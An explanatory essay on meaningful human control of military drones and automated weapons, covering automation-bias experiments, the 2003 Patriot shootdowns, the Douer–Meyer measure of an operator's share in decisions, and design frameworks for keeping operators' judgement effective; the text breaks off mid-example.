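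In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues had 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, each supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft blocked its path, avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to carry it out. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three. At the second level, software chose the heading. At the third, software also set it, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the participant only watched. A message then appeared after 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds to report whether the manoeuvre had worked, and the participant estimated the delay.

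With each step up in automation, participants estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. At three of the four levels, they pressed the same button and waited the same range of times. These levels differed in how much of the choosing and setting participants had done beforehand. An operator who only approves targets resembles the participant who only pressed the button, and the result suggests that approval alone is not enough to make a decision feel fully one's own.

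The sample was only thirteen people, and the level of automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay. Participants were also busier at lower levels of automation, which may have affected their sense of time. The ratings are easier to interpret but less surprising, because people who had done less correctly said they had contributed less.

A weaker sense of agency would matter more if operators who felt it also made worse decisions, a question Berberian and colleagues left to later research. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions a proposal that a weaker sense of agency is one reason people struggle to take over when automation fails. Sense of agency also bears on the tracing condition, which requires that someone understand their own responsibility for a strike. An operator could accept her responsibility in principle and still check less carefully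 because the strike does not feel like hers, but the flight experiment did not test this.

### Missing what the machine misses

If a drone's software marks vehicles but never people, an operator who trusts it may stop looking for people, even though they are visible on her screen. The driver in the 2016 Tesla crash made a similar mistake when he relied on his car to monitor the road and it did not recognise a lorry. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft test cannot measure this kind of error, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice.

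In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, draws on more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot air-defence system. He reports that people are very poor at staying alert when nothing unusual happens for a long time. An American general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

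An operator who only monitors also loses situation awareness, her understanding of what is happening around the machine and what it is about to do. When something goes wrong, she is slower to notice and then needs time to work out the situation before she can act. This delay means that an operator who is given control of a drone at the moment of an emergency has less control than it seems.

Better software can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-relying on an aid when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software can still leave fewer mistakes overall. If software makes ten mistakes in 100 cases and the operator catches half, five remain, but if better software makes one mistake and she misses it, only one remains. In the second case, though, the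 operator has prevented no mistakes, so an army would be wrong to count on her as a safeguard.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if the crew authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless someone stops it. These modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of automation.

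The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are more objects and they are easier to confuse. Hawley recalls that when the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. The mode's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 improved opinions of it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Army guidance had made it the default by 2002.

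The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a symbol on a Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

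The British inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the inquiry also listed causes that the crew could do little about:

- The criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, so they were very broad.
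- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other aircraft in the area.
- The battery did not have the codes for one of the standard electronic queries.
- The Tornado's device for answering queries had a fault that its crew did not know about.

American investigators concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

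Commanders then tried to make the system safer by keeping the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. They left the batteries in automatic mode. According to Hawley, radar interference later produced a false ballistic missile on the display, and the officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order made the first available launcher fire. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its seeker detected a US Navy F-18, and the interceptor hit the plane and killed the pilot.

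The two accidents happened for different reasons. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire because of a wrong label, as participants did in the drone simulation. With the F-18, nobody meant to fire at that moment. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure, so he did not understand what his order would do. The precaution that commanders had added after the first accident made this mistake possible.

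An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer because he could have stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight, and that the crews in both cases did what the Army had trained them to do. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, did not blame them either, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. A Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, summarises a review by Hawley's laboratory that blamed both designers, for automating functions without considering the effect on operators, and crews, for relying too much on the automation.

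Experiments on automation bias are criticized for using civilians who have no training and little at stake. The Patriot crews had both, so their case partly answers that objection. It can't show how common such mistakes are, because it is studied only because things went wrong. Nine of the 11 Patriot engagements in that war were against real missiles, so trusting the system usually worked, which helps explain why the crews did it. The West Point cadets' results suggest that military education may make people more careful with a machine's advice, but the Patriot crews' training seems to have made them less careful. Operators' training about the machine probably matters more than whether they are soldiers.

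### Losing skill and learning the machine's mistakes

Operators who rarely do a task themselves may forget how. The usual example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after faulty speed readings caused its autopilot to switch off and the crew stalled the aircraft. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report a concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills, but they also blame a flood of confusing alarms, so the crash does not show how much skill the pilots had lost. Hawley considers simulators an imperfect remedy because training people for the extreme situations in which they would have to take over is difficult.

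People can also learn a machine's errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which participants classified items with help from a biased AI. In one experiment, participants kept making the AI's errors after they stopped receiving its help. They made similar errors on ambiguous items too, which suggests they had learned the AI's way of classifying. A drone operator who spends months looking at vehicles that software has labelled may likewise come to see a military lorry wherever the software does. Requiring both her and the software to accept a target would then protect people less, because the two would tend to make the same mistakes.

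### One operator and several drones

Armies want one person to supervise several drones because piloting each one separately takes many people. Hawley notes that automation often reduces operators' moment-to-moment tasks but gives them more to monitor. This observation is only indirect evidence about drones, and the experiments on advice presented one decision at a time.

If an operator supervises six drones and each proposes a target every minute, she has at most ten seconds to examine each target. The level of automation determines what happens when she falls behind. If the drones need her approval, the targets wait and the army loses some opportunities, but if the drones attack unless she vetoes, they attack targets she has not examined. An arrangement that works with one drone may therefore fail with six, even with the same software and training.

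### Where automation improves decisions

Automation often helps. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* credits automated aids with a significant improvement in aviation safety. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using targeting software needed 20 people to match the performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 war. This could leave others free to check the targets, though it does not show that the 20 people chose better ones. Hawley criticizes the Patriot but thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. An operator who examined each missile would be overwhelmed.

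Distrusting a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Its AEGIS combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the Navy had taught its crews to rely on their own judgement more than the Army had.

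The students in the drone simulation often changed their answers when the machine disagreed, which did much harm there but would have helped with a better adviser. On their own, they were right 72 per cent of the time. If they had received independent advice that was right 90 per cent of the time, and had still changed their answers in 58 per cent of disagreements, their accuracy would have risen to about 82 per cent. Accepting every answer from the machine would have raised it to 90 per cent.

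AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that people in health care tests performed either slightly better with AI assistance or much worse, and that experts often struggled to recognise and recover from the AI's mistakes. An army therefore cannot predict how well an operator and a drone will perform together from how well each performs alone. It has to test them together, including in cases where the software is wrong.

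## Measuring the operator's share in a decision

Testing an operator and a drone's software together shows an army how often the pair is right, but not whether the operator makes any difference, because the software might have done equally well alone. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose to measure the operator's contribution by how uncertain the outcome still is to someone who already knows everything the machine contributed.

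### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in units called bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 95 times in 100 has only about 0.29 bits, because anyone who bets on heads will seldom be wrong, and a coin with two heads has none. If X can turn out in several ways x, each with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

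The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Douer and Meyer define the human share as

Share = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Z is the final outcome, such as a strike or no strike. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's sensor readings, Yₐ is its estimate of what the object is, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The share is 0 if these variables fully determine the outcome and 1 if they don't help predict it. When the operator receives only a recommendation Y, the formula simplifies to H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

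Suppose a machine recommends "strike" and "hold" equally often, and the operator departs from each recommendation in 5 per cent of cases. Strikes and holds are still equally common, so the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is 1 bit. Knowing the recommendation leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, so the operator's share is 29 per cent. If she departs from each recommendation in 1 per cent of cases, her share is about 8 per cent.

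The operator's share depends on more than how often she departs from the machine's recommendations. If she can only veto recommended strikes and vetoes 5 per cent of them, her share is about 14 per cent. If she departs from both kinds of recommendation in 5 per cent of cases but the machine recommends a strike only one time in ten, her share rises to 49 per cent, because the outcome was less uncertain to begin with.

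### When the machine is better than the person

Douer and Meyer predict the operator's share for an imagined weapon that detects objects and classifies each as a target or not. The operator and the machine each observe a different property of an object, such as its appearance or its radio signals. Targets give higher readings on average, but their readings overlap with those of other objects. An observer's sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and measures how well the observer can tell targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer assume that the operator knows how good the machine is, combines its classification perfectly with what she sees, and agrees with its designers about how bad each kind of mistake is.

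In the example, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and almost to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. She can still veto the machine, but a rational operator would hardly ever do so. If the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are good and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor, because a poor machine's advice is of little use even to an operator who judges poorly herself.

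The operator's share in a decision also depends on whether she agrees with the designers' values. When the machine is three times as sensitive as she is and they agree, her share is under 10 per cent. It rises to between 40 and 50 per cent if she requires more than ten times as much evidence as the machine is set to require before treating something as a target. So an operator who considers killing a civilian far worse than the designers considered it has good reason to rely less on their software, even if it detects targets much better than she can.

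The model assigns the operator the same share whether a weapon waits for her approval or attacks unless she stops it, because it ignores time and assumes she always makes the best choice. People seem to behave differently in the two cases. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) reports an experiment with 400 participants in which people contributed less when they supervised a machine that made the decisions than when it only advised them.

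### What people contributed and how they rated it

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the predictions on 60 students who played factory inspectors. Each student judged from a rectangle's height whether it represented a sound or defective item. Defective items were taller on average. A red or green square showed a machine's verdict, and after each answer the students learned whether they had been right. For half the students, the sound and defective rectangles were hard to tell apart. Everyone worked with a good machine, right 87 per cent of the time, and a poor one, right 69 per cent.

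| Student's own task | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% |

Students with the hard task and the good machine contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They overrated their own ability and would have done better by following the square every time. A second experiment with 30 students gave nearly the same result, 43 per cent. In the drone simulation, people relied too much on a robot whose advice was random, so people don't always make the same mistake.

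The second experiment also included a machine that was equally sensitive but much more likely to call an item defective. It caught nearly every defective item and wrongly flagged 65 per cent of the sound ones. Douer and Meyer had predicted that students would rely on it less and have a 73 per cent share in the decision, but the measured share was 85 per cent.

Students then rated how much they had relied on each machine and whether they could have done as well without it. Their ratings closely followed the measured shares, but depended even more on how good they thought the machine was. An operator who overrates her software may therefore feel that she adds little, even when she could correct it.

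Douer and Meyer call these ratings subjective responsibility, though the term is too broad for answers about reliance. They also asked whether a human using the machine "remains responsible" for the process. In the first experiment, students with the hard task and the good machine rated their own contribution at 2.5 out of 7 on average, but their agreement with that statement at 4.3. The two scales may not be comparable, but the difference suggests that people can consider someone responsible for a decision she contributed little to.

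### A zero share in a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a container as empty when it still holds milk.

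An alert that a container is empty is right 99.975 per cent of the time. The operators think they can judge this from memory in about 90 per cent of cases. Even when an operator believes the container still has milk, the alert is right 99.8 per cent of the time. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and going to look costs 750 shekels in lost production. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, which makes the operator's share in the decision zero.

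Douer and colleagues then told five employees about an operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. A control-room operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility, while the shift supervisor held him fully responsible and the other three gave similarly harsh ratings. The researchers call these answers anecdotal. But Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, found a similar tendency in a laboratory, where one participant worked with an automated aid and another watched. When the observers judged the other person's contribution, they gave too little weight to how good the machine was. Investigators of a drone strike could make the same mistake about an operator who had good reason to trust the software.

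However, the dairy's managers may have had reason to blame the operator for not asking the shift supervisor. In the story, the supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and the milk in a container usually lasts about four hours. The zero share is an average over all alerts, so it doesn't show whether the operator should have asked about this one. But false alerts are so rare that they cost the dairy only about 1.3 shekels per alert, so asking every time would hardly have been worth the trouble.

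Whether the operator's share is zero also depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a delay. If ruining the milk were more than about 440 times as bad as the delay, the dairy operator should go and look whenever he doubted an alert, and his share would no longer be zero. Killing a family is usually more than 440 times as bad as attacking a lorry 15 minutes late, so a drone operator could have good reason to check even if the software were as reliable as the dairy's sensors.

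### Careful and careless operators

The next table applies the formula to six operators whose machine recommends "strike" and "hold" equally often. An operator who departs from the advice does so equally often for both recommendations.

| What the operator does | Her share |
|---|---|
| Approves every recommendation without looking | 0% |
| Checks every target carefully and agrees each time | 0% |
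| Does the opposite of every recommendation | 0% |
| Departs from 5% of recommendations at random | 29% |
| Departs from the 5% that are wrong, and no others | 29% |
| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 100% |

A high share is not a sign of good judgement. Of the two operators with a share of 29 per cent, one corrects every mistake and the other mostly overrides good recommendations. If the machine had proposed a mistaken strike, the operator who checks carefully would have stopped it, but the operator who never looks would not have. The tracking condition depends on this difference, which a log of their actions does not show.

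The measure can also understate how much an operator caused a decision. Suppose half the objects are targets, an operator and a machine are each right 99 per cent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and she never looks at its recommendations. They still agree in 98 per cent of cases because both are usually right, so the formula gives her a share of only 14 per cent, although the machine had no influence on her. Douer and Meyer could reply that they want to measure her unique contribution, meaning what the machine would not have supplied without her. That is reasonable to measure, but it shows how easily the machine could replace her rather than who made the decision. To find out whether the advice influences her, an experimenter has to change the advice while keeping the picture the same.

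An operator who approves every strike without looking is replaceable, but that is a poor excuse. Her share is zero because she did not do her job, and she is to blame for that. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from legal and moral responsibility and from the duties of a role, but they also suggest that a low share can show that holding an operator liable would be unjust. This follows only if she had no duty to check or no real chance to do so. The rest of the share is not the machine's moral responsibility, since it includes the choices of the designers and the commander.

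Other ways of dividing responsibility have a similar problem. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) argue in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* that existing methods tend to put too much blame on whoever contributed more to an outcome. They propose also considering what each party could be expected to know.

### Judging a single decision

Investigators usually want to assess a single strike, which they cannot do with an average over many decisions. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore add two measures for a single event. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the person's choice was, given that information.

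In an example from Douer and Meyer, one object in five is a target, and software classifies a particular object as a target. Based on the software's classification alone, the probability that it is a target is 72 per cent. Based on the operator's own observation alone, it is 1 per cent, and the best combination of the two gives 8 per cent. The operator rejects the software's advice. Douer and Meyer credit her with 79 per cent of the information, because the combined estimate is much closer to hers than to the software's. The object turns out to be a target, but they still rate her decision as fully reasonable.

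This is fairer than judging her by the result. But "reasonable" here depends on the value she attaches to each outcome. An operator who did not care about civilians could attack a very doubtful target and still get a perfect score. An inquiry would have to replace her values with those the law requires, but the law sets no numerical value on a civilian's life or a destroyed radar.

### Detecting approval that has become a formality

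The average share is still useful for noticing when an operator's approval no longer affects anything. Suppose later checks show that software was wrong in 5 per cent of its recommendations, but the operator departed from only one in 1,000. She must have missed at least 49 of every 50 mistakes. Her share is about 1 per cent, whereas someone who corrected every mistake would have 29 per cent. When people know which recommendations were wrong, counting the mistakes she caught is better. The share is more useful when nobody could inspect the targets afterwards, because calculating it requires only the log. A share near zero is then a reason to investigate, for instance by testing her in training with recommendations known to be wrong.

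A short log is weak evidence of an operator's share. An operator who has approved 100 recommendations in a row could still depart from 3 per cent of them in the long run, which would give her a share of about 19 per cent in the evenly balanced case. A long log can also mislead, because the formula assumes constant conditions and people get tired. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) presents a model for changing conditions and warns of a "Responsibility Cliff" when fatigue reduces a person's ability to detect targets. An army could look for such a cliff by comparing the first and last hours of many shifts.

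Designers can also estimate the operator's share before they build anything. An operator who will see only the software's label can add nothing useful, like someone who presses a button when a bulb lights up. The designers can either give her a separate source of information or stop counting her as a safeguard. But legislators should not require a minimum share, because an army could meet it by buying worse software or by ordering its operators to reject one recommendation in 20 at random.

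## Designing the drone and its controls for human judgement

An operator can correct a machine only if its designers give her the time, information and controls to do so. Value-sensitive design is a method for addressing such needs while engineers are still developing a technology. It starts from the view that technology is not neutral, because its moral effects depend on its design as well as its use.

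Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Design for Human Autonomy*, describe a closely related method with five phases. Designers find out whom the technology will affect and what those people value. They turn the values into requirements, deal with conflicts between them, test prototypes, and keep monitoring the product in use, since some effects appear only then. The first phase is difficult for a military drone because many of the people it will affect live where it will fly. Its makers can hardly consult them in person, so someone else has to represent them.

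### From a value to a test

"The operator decides" is too vague to guide a drone's design or inspection. Designers can make it specific with a value hierarchy, which has the value at the top, norms that spell it out in the middle, and measurable requirements at the bottom. Here, the operator counts as deciding about a strike if she would stop it when she found a good reason to, and if she has a fair chance of finding such a reason. The table lists requirements based on this definition for an imagined drone, and its figures are only illustrative.

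| Norm | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| She has time to judge the target | She can look at it for 12 seconds before she has to act | Shorten the time until operators start to miss mistakes |
| She has the information to judge it | The screen shows live video of the target and its surroundings, and a warning if the picture is old or blocked | Stage attacks in which the label is wrong and the picture shows why |
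| She can stop the attack | The drone turns away within two seconds of her command, and by itself if the link fails | Give the command, and cut the link, at different points in the approach |

The operator and the drone together need 14 seconds, during which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 390 metres. In the Ukrainian trial, drones had to acquire a vehicle from at least 500 metres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, that distance would leave about 18 seconds before impact, which is enough. At 150 kilometres an hour it would leave only 12, and the design would fail with the same operator, screen and button. The designers would then have to slow the drone down, let it circle, or make it wait for approval.

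The tests need enough staged mistakes to estimate how often an operator would miss one. An operator who stops all of 20 could still miss about 14 per cent in the long run. She would have to stop about 60 in a row to support the claim that she misses fewer than 5 per cent. Testers also have to include lawful targets, because otherwise an operator who stops every attack will pass.

The phrase "the operator decides" doesn't imply 12 seconds rather than eight. The hierarchy shows where someone made a choice, so that others can dispute it, but it doesn't prove that a requirement is right.

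A long wait also conflicts with the army's interest in hitting a lorry before it drives away. Van de Poel and colleagues list four ways to handle such conflicts. Designers can put both values on one scale and choose the design with the best total, though this means giving a civilian's life a value on that scale. They can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. They can specify a value differently, for example by having the operator decide about a whole column of vehicles instead of each one. Or they can invent something that removes the conflict, such as a drone that circles out of danger while the operator looks.

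Minimum requirements seem best for the operator's decision time and her ability to abort, because a better picture is of no use to an operator who cannot stop a strike. Changing the specification of human control is riskier, since an army could present almost any weakening of her role as a new specification. Testing operators on the same staged mistakes under the old and new specifications would show whether the change had weakened her role.

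### Four properties of a controllable system

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties that designers can work on directly, because tracking and tracing do not specify what an engineer should build. Their examples are self-driving cars and hiring software, but each property also applies to drones.

The system should have an explicit moral operational design domain. Car makers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a car can drive itself, such as a dry motorway. The moral version also specifies where the system ought to operate. For example, a drone's software may recognise armoured vehicles as reliably beside a hospital as in an empty field, but the commander may still have good reason to keep the drone away from the hospital. Software can enforce a border on a map, but it can't enforce "no excessive harm"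 in the same way. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the moral boundary will stay blurred, so people must be able to judge when the system is about to cross it. Those people may also conclude that no use of the system is acceptable.

People and machines should have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other's limits. Suppose the software labels a lorry "hostile" because it matches a vehicle type, and the operator takes the label to mean that there are fighters inside. The software and the operator may both be working as intended, but the label misleads her. "Matches military lorry" would be more accurate. The Patriot officer had a similar problem when he readied his launchers without realising that the batteries were in automatic mode.

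A person's responsibility should not exceed her authority to control the system, and her authority should not exceed her ability. Under this rule, an operator with two seconds to veto a strike must not be held responsible, because she has the authority to stop it but not the ability. The better remedy is to give her more time, but an army could also satisfy the rule by keeping the two-second limit and declaring that she is not responsible. A commander could even lower his own responsibility by learning less about the drone. The rule is therefore more useful for requiring designers to increase people's ability than for assigning blame.

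Finally, explicit links should connect the drone's actions to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Whoever sets the drone's criteria for ranking targets should realise at the time that they are deciding whom to attack. After a strike, investigators should be able to find that decision easily. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. These links require records of the criteria, the software version and what the operator saw. A one-way drone destroys any record it carries, so the military unit must store the drone's settings before launch.

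The four properties come in degrees. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard them as necessary but not sufficient, and don't say how much of each is needed. A system could have all four and still serve an unjust purpose, just as an unlawful attack can be under meaningful human control.

### Aligning the rival frameworks

By 2025 there were many such proposals. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, compares work on weapons, cars and health care and derives nine principles meant to fit any autonomous system. Tracking and tracing are two of them. The other seven are:

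- Distinguish people who influence the machine from a distance, such as legislators and designers, from those close to its operation.
- Consider the whole system, including the organisations around the machine, and test its parts.
- Apply the idea of control both when designing a system and when evaluating one already in use.
- Keep improving the system, through deliberate changes by designers and regulators and through what users and machines learn from experience.
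- Involve a broad range of the people concerned.
- Make clear how the person and the machine share or exchange control.
- Build in redundancy, so that one failure does not end in disaster.

The main addition is redundancy, which Calvert found missing from the existing theory. A drone could have a second way to receive an abort command, or a second person could watch for mistakes. The second person helps little if both people see the same wrong label, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

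The principle about learning needs care when applied to weapons, because once a drone changes its own software during a mission, its commander can no longer rely on earlier test results to know how it will behave.

Calvert thinks most of the rival frameworks agree more than their defenders suppose. The hardest position for him to reconcile with the others is Mary Cummings's. She argues that meaningful human control is not enough because people make mistakes with automation and machines do some tasks better, and she would have authorities certify machines for those tasks. Calvert replies that certification fits within meaningful human control, since the certifier is a person who influences the machine from a distance. His reply makes the terms compatible but doesn't settle the dispute, because Cummings and her critics can agree that a certifier has some control and still disagree about whether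 an operator must be able to stop the certified drone.

### Who makes the moral decisions

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives a stricter definition. People must be in a position to make all moral decisions, with enough time and information, and machines must make none. A moral decision is any decision that affects human values, which include privacy and safety as well as life. Deciding to do nothing, or to leave the matter to someone else, can also be moral decisions.

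On this definition a machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made. When a crew launches a guided torpedo, they have already decided to sink the ship, and the torpedo carries out that decision. The case is less clear for a mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain kind of ship, and less clear still for an uncrewed vessel with orders to "neutralise" whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that experts must judge whether the machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders.

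"Freedom" is hard to apply to software that only calculates. A more practical test might be whether the person who gave the order could have said, before launch, which objects it covered. The torpedo's crew could have done so, but the person who told the vessel to neutralise threats could not, because the answer depends on how the vessel's classifier responds to ships nobody has seen yet.

Under this definition, a great many decisions also count as moral. A surveillance drone affects people's privacy whenever it flies low over a village, so its altitude and route are moral matters. If a person had to make every such decision during the flight, the drone would hardly be autonomous. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore combine real-time control with prior control, which people exercise before the moral problem arises. People have more time to think beforehand but better information in real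 time.

They describe the possible combinations as team design patterns, which are reusable plans for dividing work between people and machines. *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* had earlier proposed such patterns for moral decisions. The table applies the main patterns to a drone that may encounter civilians and adds a weakness of each.

| Pattern | What happens | Weakness |
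|---|---|---|
| A person takes over when a moral question arises | The operator notices civilians and decides whether the drone may stay low | She has to notice them |
| A person decides beforehand | The commander forbids low flight over civilians and the drone keeps to this | He may not have foreseen the situation |
| People decide beforehand and again at the last moment | The commander sets the rule and the operator confirms each low pass | It takes more work and needs a link |
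| Software recognises the question and hands it over | The drone detects civilians and asks the operator | Nobody gets a warning if it fails to detect them |
| Software answers the question | The drone chooses its altitude using a built-in model of people's values | No person considers the case |

The last pattern seems to violate the definition. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that people might still control such a drone indirectly if they supplied all of its values. But as with the uncrewed vessel, the software would still have to interpret those general values in a particular village.

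### Testing the patterns on soldiers and health workers

Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers work with unarmed, dog-shaped robots in virtual reality, walking on a treadmill through a mission after an explosion in a block of flats. Several soldiers said that control mattered but should not add to their work, as it would if they had to approve many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The researchers therefore added requirements to limit communication and to show where each robot was and what it was doing.

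These requirements conflict, because every status report adds to what there is to read. The soldiers came back a week later to discuss their values, and one said he would always put care before speed. That commitment is easier to make in a workshop than in combat. The trial was an early design exercise and did not compare the patterns.

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of dividing decisions between people and software, using a simulated hospital in a pandemic. Seven health professionals assigned patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and untreated patients got worse as they waited. After a round alone, each professional was to work through all three arrangements. In the first, software gave advice and the professional made every decision. In the second, software assigned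 the difficult cases to the professional and handled the rest, though the professional could change the assignment. In the third, software decided everything while the professional watched, unable to intervene.

The professionals felt most in control when they received advice, which combined the answers of ten non-experts. But when the advice contradicted them, many took that as a sign to change their decision. One, who thought the advice came from doctors, reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best".

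Sharing the cases with the software was faster, which the professionals liked, but most found it hard to keep an overview. The software's decisions used up beds that they needed for their own patients, so they felt they had to monitor its cases as well as their own. An operator who shares a target area with autonomous drones could have the same trouble, since each strike changes what is left to decide.

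When the software decided everything, the professionals were uncomfortable and felt little responsibility, although they had supplied its values themselves by answering four questions about whether to give priority by age, profession, sex and family situation. The software scored a patient with severe symptoms at 3 and required 2.5 for intensive care. Each answer could add or subtract 0.25, so three answers against such a patient, with no preference on the fourth question, would move the patient to the ordinary ward. Supplying the values did not make anyone feel in control, even those who noticed that the software was following their answers.

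People can influence a machine's decisions considerably without feeling that they control it. This is a problem when people control a drone through choices they make beforehand. A commander who sets the criteria for targets may have more influence over who dies than anyone else, and still feel that the outcome has little to do with him. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that software should explain in advance what a person's settings will lead to, for instance by simulating their effects. A commander could then see which of 50 recorded vehicles the drone would have attacked.

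The study had seven participants, who tried the three arrangements in the same order, so it cannot show how large these effects are. It also mainly measured what people felt. The professionals felt in control while they deferred to ten strangers, so a questionnaire about control is not enough to show that an operator has it.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, propose a more objective test for software that hands moral decisions to people. They count how often the software wrongly keeps such a decision and how often the operator takes it back. If the robot keeps ten decisions it should have handed over and the operator takes back seven, she has seven hits and three misses. They consider it less serious if she also takes over decisions that raise no moral question. That is true of a single decision,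 but an operator who took over every decision would score perfectly while running out of time. Five experts who discussed the approach also wanted interviews after each simulation, since good results alone do not reveal the reasons behind them.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) raises a more general version of the soldiers' worry about workload. It calls it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit their capacities to meet a requirement for control, and it proposes replacing "control" with "command". But people can limit some functions without limiting others. A drone that has to wait before attacking can still navigate, avoid obstacles and search by itself.

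### Four moral theories and four screens

Even if a person makes every moral decision, designers choose what she sees while deciding, and moral theories suggest different things to show her. Suppose two soldiers on a United Nations peace mission use a drone to watch an area where insurgents operate. One leads the team and talks to headquarters, and the other follows the drone's pictures on a tablet. The drone is unarmed, but the soldiers' reports may lead others to attack. The drone has found an object that its software cannot classify.

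| Theory | What matters | What the tablet could show |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Good and bad consequences | Bars for the expected effects on the troops and on local people, over an area and period that the operator can change |
| Deontology | Duties and rights | Duties that may apply, such as protecting civilians, and a button for consulting a superior |
| Relational ethics | How people depend on each other | Who runs a nearby hospital, and who relies on it for work, food or water |
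| Virtue ethics | Good character and practical wisdom | Virtues that the situation calls for, and how an admired officer handled a similar case |

The utilitarian aid is the easiest to program. For instance, software could choose the drone's altitude by rating each option for the troops' safety, local goodwill and the drone's chance of returning, with weights of 5, 3 and 1:

- Flying high rates 2, 0 and 2, so its score is 5×2 + 3×0 + 1×2 = 12.
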